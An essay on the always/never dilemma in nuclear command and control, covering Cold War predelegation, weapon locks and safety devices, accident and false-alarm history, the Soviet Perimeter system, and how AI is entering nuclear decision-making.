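# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and its lessons for controllable AI

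## What Feaver's dilemma says and why the two demands conflict

A state that relies on nuclear weapons wants them always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never to work otherwise, but measures that serve one demand often weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who has held custody of American nuclear weapons since 1945. Designers of AI systems face a comparable pair of demands, since they want a system that does its work and also stops when told.

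Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained both demands to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Nuclear deterrence works only if adversaries believe that the United States could strike back even after a devastating attack. If they thought a massive or clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, they would have a powerful incentive to strike first, and early, in any crisis. Feaver says that a system would "fail impotent" if the force were unusable when the president properly ordered its use. But a single detonation might also start an escalation that threatens civilisation, so leaders need high assurance that no accident or unauthorised person can cause one.

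The two demands conflict because an enemy attack, a broken radio or a confused officer can prevent any condition that must hold before a weapon can fire. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an officer fails to act on a genuine order one time in a hundred and acts on a false order one time in a thousand. If two officers must both act, and their errors are independent, wrongful launches fall to one in a million but failures to launch rise to almost two in a hundred. If either officer can act alone, failures to launch fall to one in ten thousand but wrongful launches rise to almost two in a thousand. In a real crisis the errors would probably not be independent, because the same fear and the same false report would reach both officers. Better training or a clearer radio link can lower both error rates at once. Feaver allowed for this when he told the senators that measures for one side "can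 compromise" the other, and that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not make the dilemma worse.

### Positive and negative control

Specialists call the "always" side positive control, the assurance that forces will carry out an authorised order, and the "never" side negative control, the assurance that nothing happens by accident or without authority. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, uses these terms to describe how states balance the two demands. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that link warning, decision and launch. Narang's main example of negative control is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command quantifies the "always" side with an estimate of the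 probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon.

Cold War documents use the same words differently. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American long-range bombers and land-based missiles, called its procedure for bombers that took off on warning of an attack "Positive Control" or "fail safe". As Burr (2010) explains, the bombers returned to base unless their pilots received a "go" message. The default was no attack, so the procedure served the "never" side despite the name "Positive Control".

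But the Air Force wanted the procedure for the sake of "always". In the US Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958), the chief of staff complained that the alert bombers were vulnerable on the ground because warning was poor, decisions were slow and SAC lacked the authority to launch them. With a fixed turn-back point, SAC could send the bombers up at the first alarm and have them turn back if it proved false. He reported tests in which 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word. In a war, the other 5% would have turned for home and so failed impotent. He expected better communications to fix most of this shortfall, but he saw no equivalent procedure for missiles, which nobody could turn back.

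The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* uses "positive control" in yet another way, as one part of "surety" along with safety and security. Surety as a whole covers both the "always" and the "never".

### Civilian control as a third demand

American leaders also wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons far more tightly than they control ordinary arms. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017), a chapter comparing nuclear with cyber weapons, treats this as the third demand in a trilemma. It is separate from "never" because a general who fires under authority that the president granted years earlier breaks no rule, even though no civilian has decided on that strike. Civilian control can also make the original dilemma worse. If only the president can give the order, an enemy who kills the president or cuts his communications may disable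 the force without destroying any missiles.

None of the three demands guards against a foolish order from someone authorised to give it. Feaver defines "never" as no accidental and no unauthorised use, and a reckless presidential order is neither. That gap largely prompted the 2017 hearing, the first on the subject by the foreign relations committee of either house since 1976. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), chairman Bob Corker observes that once the president has given the order and officers have verified it, "there is no way to revoke it." General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, replied in effect that the military does not follow orders blindly and that a nuclear order must satisfy the laws of war. His answer is less reassuring about lawful but unwise orders than about unlawful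 ones.

### When leaders let go of the weapons

Feaver's book also supplied the standard terms for who holds control. Central leaders keep the ability to use the weapons under assertive control and pass it down to commanders under delegative control. Assertive control favours "never", but a force cut off from its leaders may do nothing. A delegative force can still fire in that situation, and Narang describes it as designed to "fail deadly". In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992/93), Feaver examined states that were just acquiring nuclear weapons. Reliable data on their arrangements were scarce, so he offered a deductive framework of the factors likely to shape them.

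Narang objects to giving each state one fixed label, because the same state moves between the two. He argues that every state at some point gives the people who hold its weapons the ability to use them, and that states differ in when they do so. The United States did so in peacetime for much of its Cold War force. A missile submarine's crew, for example, could launch even after losing contact with Washington. China appears to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike.

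Pakistan is the clearest example of how a fixed label can mislead. In peacetime it seems to keep its weapons under tight central control, in storage and not ready to fire. Narang expects that to change quickly if the Indian army mobilised. Crews would assemble the short-range Nasr missiles, which are meant for use against advancing Indian troops, and move them towards the front. After that, there might be few if any physical controls to stop the crews from firing. An observer who classified Pakistan in peacetime would call its control assertive, and that label would be wrong in a crisis, when it matters most.

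Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls this pattern "conditional control" and argues that the handover itself is dangerous. Readying the weapons can look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Military officers also gain influence over nuclear decisions, and political oversight weakens, when everyone is most uncertain about what is happening. The evidence for such classifications is thin because states hide these arrangements, and Narang presents several of his own as hypotheses.

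He also defines delegation by ability, whatever the rules say about authority. The difference mattered on American B-52 bombers. Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who recalled that no electronic interlock kept a B-52 crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Crews had no authority to attack without the "go" message, but they were able to, and SAC's turn-back procedure depended on their obedience.

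### Predelegation

Predelegation gives chosen commanders, who already have the ability to use nuclear weapons, the authority to do so. The president grants it in advance, under stated conditions, in case nobody can reach him when the time comes. Dwight Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with weapons for the air defence of American territory, and in May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation. His officials then spent years on the detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces them, with some passages still secret. The recipients included the heads of SAC, European Command and Atlantic Command. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, all of them three- or four-star officers.

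Eisenhower's officials were plainly trying to satisfy both demands decades before Feaver coined his terms. In their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the commander's authority to act without the president as an emergency measure for a time when an attack might disrupt communications. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or his successor, and the commander had to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States remained the president's decision unless communication with him had become impossible. In their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the chiefs also told that commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

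Eisenhower tightened the wording himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. But the conditions were still broad because, as Burr points out, they did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun US troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the head of European Command could have responded with nuclear weapons.

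The case for predelegation is strong on the "always" side. An enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, because the orders are already in the commanders' safes. Feaver and Geers add that predelegation is nearly free, whereas a communications network hardened against every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive, if it could be built at all. Predelegation is also quicker than working down the constitutional line of succession, whose members might be dead, out of contact or unprepared to run a nuclear war. The president keeps legal authority throughout and can make the conditions as narrow as he likes.

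Predelegation exists for the moment when nobody can reach the president, so it cannot depend on a code that only the president's staff can send. The commander must already have everything that a genuine launch order requires. The officers below him can check that an order is properly authenticated, but not whether the president is really out of reach or the attack has really happened. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain. A better lock would not remove the problem, since a lock that could stop a disloyal commander could also stop a loyal one whose president was dead, so preventing misuse depends on the commander's integrity.

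Feaver and Geers give some reason to worry about that. General Curtis LeMay, then the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. He was planning to strike first on his own judgement, whereas the declassified instructions that followed describe responding to an attack.

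Even an honest commander would have had to follow conditions written in advance for a war nobody could foresee. Project Furtherance, a plan from the 1960s, provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or disappeared. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders target either country alone and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

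The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorities in 1976. Corker told the 2017 hearing that no general or admiral has the authority to order nuclear use. But Feaver and Geers wrote the same year that the public record does not show whether any predelegation survives.

### Rules, people and workarounds

Predelegation depends on trust in people, and Feaver made this point more generally in his testimony. In nuclear command, he said, software trumps hardware and "wetware" trumps software. Hardware is the technology, such as a PAL. Software is the rules for using it, such as who holds the PAL codes and who may pass them on. Wetware is the reliability of the people who apply the rules and the relations between civilian and military leaders. Past reviews of the American system found some faulty equipment, but more often they found problems with rules and people.

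One such problem is what Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find a way round the restriction. Leaders may not know about the workaround or may not understand its effects. Feaver told the senators that reviews had found this, but he cited no particular case, so his testimony doesn't show how often it happens or how much damage it does. If he is right, "always" and "never" do not simply trade off against each other. A new restriction may slow a proper launch and, once crews have learned to get round it, do little to prevent an improper one.

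Feaver thought that humans introduce risks but can also catch mistakes, so he did not recommend taking them out of the system. The reforms he liked best would give the president and his advisers more time to spot errors. He suggested missile defences against North Korea, and communications that would keep the president in touch with his advisers under the worst conditions. But a reform that gained time by making the arsenal unusable in a crisis would undermine deterrence and could make nuclear war more likely.

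He told the committee that "there is no single optimal solution." The right balance depends on a country's adversaries and on technology, and both change, so leaders have to keep adjusting it. He urged Congress to keep up its oversight and to be very cautious about writing any particular fix into law.

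## Locks, safety devices and the organisations around them

Crews stored the nuclear core of early American weapons separately and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight, so a crash or fire before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. This was awkward on a bomber and impossible on a missile. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the core inside. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, traces the change to the Cold War demand for reliability and readiness. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons as complete systems. With the core permanently in place, the "never" requirement depended on switches that kept electrical energy away from the detonators.

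### Goldsboro and the early switches

The "ready/safe" switches were weaker than their designers believed. Many ran on a small motor that turned when the aircraft supplied 28 volts, and loose wires in a crash could supply the same voltage. Designers also used environmental sensing devices, which block the firing signal until they detect the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft is exposed to much the same acceleration and air pressure as one the crew drops on purpose.

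On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute with little damage. In a 1969 memo the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that the accident had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that only a low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Jones also knew of flights on which shorted wires or human error had left that kind of switch enabled. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) counts six safety devices on the bomb, five of which failed.

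The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo under the Freedom of Information Act and published *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review by a former missile launch officer, reports that Schlosser also obtained a document listing at least 1,200 nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2014), alarmist accounts generally inflate the chance that such accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion, but official reassurance calls for equal caution. In most incidents only one or two things went wrong, but Goldsboro came much closer to a nuclear explosion.

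### The Walske criteria and the strong link

The military had already tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Some agencies then took such figures to mean the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them.

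In March 1968 Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, set the safety criteria for nuclear weapons. They apply before a weapon receives its "prearm" signal, an early step in a real launch or release. The probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or one in a million per accident in an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) defines a detonation as a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. If every weapon on Schlosser's list had met the standard, and every incident had been a full accident, the chance of at least one detonation would have been about 0.12%.

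Nobody could confirm such figures by testing. Wolfgang notes that proving a one-in-a-million failure rate would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would need. Sandia's engineers instead burned and crushed components, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and shorted, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers could not foresee every accident, so they looked for a design that would fail predictably in any of them.

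Their answer, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, begins with a barrier that keeps stray energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Energy can pass only through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens when it receives a complex signal pattern very unlikely to occur by chance. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. But a hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so designers add a "weak link", a part essential to detonation that fails at a much lower temperature, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way. Wolfgang compares the strong and weak links to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, where the ice cream melts before the padlock softens.

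Both devices can undermine the "always" requirement. A strong link that fails to recognise a genuine signal leaves the weapon useless, as does a weak link that breaks in storage. When Sandia wanted sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability. The newer design avoids part of this conflict because the military requires full reliability in normal conditions but does not expect a weapon to work after a fire. A weak link can therefore melt in a fire without violating the reliability requirement. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as improving safety without compromising reliability, though that is the laboratory's account of its own work.

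### Codes that crews already had

Permissive action links (PALs) are meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorisation, rather than to prevent accidents as strong and weak links do. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an air base in West Germany where German pilots had virtual control of American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran for their aircraft without permission. The sentry was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, reports that Agnew told this story in Sandia's documentary *Always/Never*. The Kennedy administration ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe, and Sandia National Laboratories developed them.

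A permissive action link (PAL) leaves a crew unable to use its weapons, even when ordered to, if the unlock code cannot reach them. Strategic Air Command avoided much of that risk by leaving its locks open or doing without them. Its bombs had working PALs in storage, but Blair reports that crews set them to zero when they loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. The crews of Minuteman missiles, the main land-based force, needed no unlock code from outside until 1977.

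Blair (2015) claims that before 1977 the code on the panel that unlocked the Minuteman missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. He says the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress it had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. But Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. He also quotes SAC's own history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch control centre. So whatever the digits were, the crew had the code in the room with them, and the lock did little to prevent an unauthorised launch.

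The change resulted from an effort to save money. SAC wanted to employ fewer crews, and because each crew would then be on duty more often, it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons. SAC compensated with new panels that would not unlock the missiles until the crew entered a code sent with the launch order.

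### Improving both sides at once

Strategic Command's estimate for the "always" side covers everything from sending the message to releasing the weapon, including authentication and PAL operations. The values are secret. The Nautilus Institute gives an invented example in which a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85% of the time. The chance of success is then 76.5%, but Strategic Command's reliability figure for the weapon would still be 90%, because it leaves out the crew and the communications. A peacetime figure may also be a poor guide to performance in war, when an attack would destroy radio links and command posts.

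The command treats 99% connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable for one backup radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos. This standard is far looser than Walske's one in a million, though the two measure different things. Other missiles can take the place of one that fails to launch, but nothing makes up for an accidental detonation.

To illustrate how far better design can help both sides of the dilemma, suppose that a lock fails to open on command 1% of the time and opens wrongly 1% of the time, and that each lock fails independently of the others.

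| Arrangement | Fails to open on command | Opens wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series (both must open) | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two in parallel (either is enough) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Using two locks, like using two launch officers, reduces one risk in the always/never dilemma but increases the other. Three locks with a majority vote require a more complicated mechanism, but they reduce both risks about thirtyfold, because two locks must fail in the same way at the same time to cause an error.

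Blair explains that one crew in a Minuteman squadron can vote to launch all fifty of its missiles, but the missiles then wait at least half an hour, during which any of the other four crews can veto the launch. If an attack has killed the other crews, the missiles launch after the delay. The arrangement lets crews stop an unauthorised launch ("never") without preventing a lone surviving crew from retaliating ("always").

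This arithmetic holds only if the locks fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each lock's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts, that disables all three. Each lock still fails 1% of the time, but the majority vote now fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. Sandia relies on the same multiplication when it combines two safety subsystems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, to reach one in a million. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. The Minuteman veto is also vulnerable to a shared cause. In October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off a launch control centre in Wyoming from fifty missiles for almost an hour. Blair was concerned that the underground centres had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

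### Why the devices came late

Engineers had a workable design by the early 1970s, but persuading the military to install it took much longer. In 1974 the Sandia scientists Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy took burned circuit boards to a briefing for officials. They worried most about bombs on SAC aircraft waiting on runways, where a fuel fire could set off the battery that arms the weapon. Military officials thought the weapons were safe enough, and some were indignant that the laboratories had criticised their own products. Schlosser's sources remembered a senior Pentagon official, Donald Cotter, replying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The narrator of *Always/Never* says only that Cotter found the briefing "sobering". Burr admires the film but notes that it also leaves out the missing Minuteman codes.

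By 1990 only about half the stockpile had the new safety design. Altering almost every weapon would have been expensive, so the Pentagon preferred to wait until it replaced them. Weaver also blames overconfidence, which arose because no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the existing precautions seemed to work. In the 1980s the Navy rejected a less sensitive explosive for the W-88 submarine missile warhead. It would have been safer in an accident, but its extra weight would have reduced each missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

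### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked how safe any organisation could make nuclear weapons, and compared two theories. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. High reliability theorists reply that a well-designed organisation can be far more dependable than the people in it. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that Sagan took from their work, including leaders who put safety first, independent backups and a habit of learning from near misses.

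American nuclear command should have been a favourable case for the optimists, because the stakes were enormous and the military had discipline and money. Yet Sagan found a series of dangerous errors during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles intended for tests. It launched the tenth over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October, as scheduled before the crisis. According to Sagan's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), leaders in Washington did not know about the launch. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn of the warheads and then mistake the test for an attack. Each step followed a plan, and the danger came from the combination of steps, as Perrow's theory would predict.

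At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation from Washington, an extreme example of what Feaver calls the paradox of control. In *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, a newspaper report on Sagan's findings, Connor writes that when investigators arrived after the Cuban missile crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out. Such concealment poses a difficulty for high reliability theory, because an organisation cannot learn from a near miss that its members hide.

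On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey told the North American air defence headquarters that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The report should have been checked against other radars, but they were not operating. The office that normally warned of passing satellites had been busy with other crisis work.

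### When backups cause accidents

Engineers and high reliability theorists rely on redundancy, meaning extra devices or people in case one fails. Sagan argues that redundancy can cause accidents, partly because extra safeguards make a system more complex and its operators overconfident. In *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book for The American Scholar, he cites an incident in August 2007, when airmen at Minot in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. Several people should have checked the missiles, and each assumed that someone else had. The aircraft flew to Louisiana, and for 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that the weapons were missing.

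A backup can also mislead people who wrongly believe it is independent. In November 1961 SAC headquarters lost contact with its early warning radar at Thule in Greenland, and found its line to the air defence headquarters in Colorado dead too. Officers thought two separate failures at once so unlikely that they suspected an attack, and SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for take-off. The failure of a single AT&T switch had cut both connections. The company had promised separate circuits but never provided them.

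After the September 11 attacks, Sagan applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that more guards might mean less security. He gave three reasons: one cause can defeat several safeguards, people shirk when others share the job, and people who feel protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system that supported two of the three. This work shows that planners should check whether a backup is independent before they count on it. But Bunn points out in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, and Sagan accepts, that it does not show extra guards to be useless.

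### The record without a detonation

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which is the obvious reply to Schlosser and Sagan. In one of the worst accidents, in September 1980, a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that fell about seventy feet and punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded eight and a half hours later, killing one person and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but searchers found the warhead intact. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Leveson (2019) credits simple mechanical safety design for the absence of accidental detonations. The Union of Concerned Scientists also accepts that the record suggests the probability of an accidental detonation is small, though not zero.

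Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan writes that the military had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributes the problems to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence. He also treats near misses as evidence, which a count of detonations would leave out.

The accident record is also too short to prove much. If each of 32 serious accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. It would take about three million accidents without a detonation to confirm Walske's one-in-a-million figure from experience alone, with the usual 95% confidence. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) compares confidence based on the record to that of a turkey before Thanksgiving, which has been fed every day of its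 life. The stronger evidence that modern weapons are safe is engineers' knowledge of how their parts fail. That evidence covers accidents to the weapon, but not a crew launching a working missile by mistake.

Podvig (2014) notes Sagan's conclusion that nuclear forces are not inherently complex and tightly coupled, and that a country could in theory have reliable deterrence without such accidents. American leaders went much further and asked for forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, whether or not the Soviet Union had struck first. Some of the conflict between "always" and "never" therefore came from how much they included in "always". SAC kept armed bombers in the air around the clock until January 1968, when one carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule and spread plutonium over the ice. The flights stopped the next day. In 1991 President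 George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off high alert and moved their weapons into storage, though the bombers could still be ready to fly within 24 hours.

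## Automating warning, retaliation and targeting

Strategic Air Command could send its bombers up on a false alarm and then recall them, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. A country that fears losing its land-based missiles to a first strike may therefore plan to fire them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. This policy, launch on warning, serves "always" because an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. It threatens "never" because leaders would act on sensor readings, before any warhead had exploded.

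A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Officers spend part of that time judging whether the warning is real, and crews need several minutes to receive an order and fire. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the whole process may shrink to "mere minutes", though in other scenarios leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. Shorter timelines give planners more reason to automate work that people used to do.

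### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

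On 3 June 1980 Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the air defence headquarters' own sensors showed no sign of an attack, and the numbers kept changing erratically. Engineers later blamed a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. The warning line constantly carried test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

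In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more because sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered its sensors. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he attributed the warning to computer error and did not report it to his superiors. If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once, though they too could have doubted the warning.

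Arithmetic supports the officers' scepticism. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every two years and that the chance of a real attack is 1% a year. Only about one alarm in fifty would be real, so if a machine fired on every alarm, almost every launch would start a war by mistake. If a radar that detects every real attack and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand also reported an attack, the chance that it was real would rise to about 95%. But radars detect a missile only some way into its flight, so waiting for them uses up some of the little time available for launch on warning. A real attack is also more likely in a crisis, so officers would then have better reason to believe any alarm, including a false one.

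### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer to the fear of a decapitating strike was Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz describe most of the sequence, and former Soviet officers have described the last step:

1. The leadership switches the system on, probably during a crisis.
2. A network of sensors monitors radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
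3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too, and passes launch authority to a junior crew in a protected bunker.
5. The crew can then launch command rockets, which broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

Accounts differ on how automatic the Soviet Perimeter system was. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "semiautonomous". Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system, said that the crew always made the final decision, while other veterans described designs that needed no crew. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered such a design and rejected it. Even with a crew, the human check may have been weak, since officers sealed in a bunker would have known little beyond the sensor data.

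Perimeter was a form of predelegation in which a machine checked the conditions. It was safer than launch on warning in one respect, because it required an actual explosion. Yarynich argued that it reduced the pressure to act hastily, since a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. But its two automatic conditions were not independent, because a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could have both set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership.

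### Where AI is entering nuclear command

In the debate about AI, "nuclear command" can mean several things. A machine might hold launch authority, as Perimeter would without its crew. It might help detect an attack, or help leaders interpret a warning and compare their options. AI outside NC3 can also influence a nuclear decision, through conventional intelligence and targeting systems whose reports reach the same leaders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and far more systems feed into them or could do so.

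In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report some movement since then, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They add that at the Pentagon nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) goes further and says AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence, targeting and decision support. But its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence for neighbouring systems than for NC3 itself.

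Governments have made promises mainly about launch authority. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Under section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person selects the target and authorises the attack, whereas a human "on the loop" can only stop an attack.

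The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and section 1638 covers its execution, but neither covers the information on which a president decides. The Trump administration's May 2026 report is broader, since it promises a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. But the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks on how to enforce the principle. Perimeter could arguably have satisfied the Biden-Xi statement, because it had a crew.

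### Automating the threat itself

A state might also automate its launch decision to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz take this argument from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Two nuclear powers in a confrontation resemble two drivers heading straight for each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. In Feaver's terms, a state that automates its launch decision weakens "never" so that its enemy will believe in "always".

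They tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. All participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO. They then read an explicit threat of nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, with either Putin or an automated system deciding whether to launch. The first study, in 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed NATO using those weapons against Russian forces, compared with 11% in the other group. The automated group also rated an accidental launch 13 points more likely.

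The effect was weaker in two later studies, which dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the second study, about 1,060 members of the public still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Putin. The third study surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated. They were still about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the politicians did not find them more credible.

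All three studies asked British people about one imaginary crisis and told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that to its enemies, or to prove that it could not quietly switch the machine off again. The studies do not recommend automated launch, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs something close to it, its own "dead hand", because faster and stealthier weapons could destroy its command system before a president could respond.

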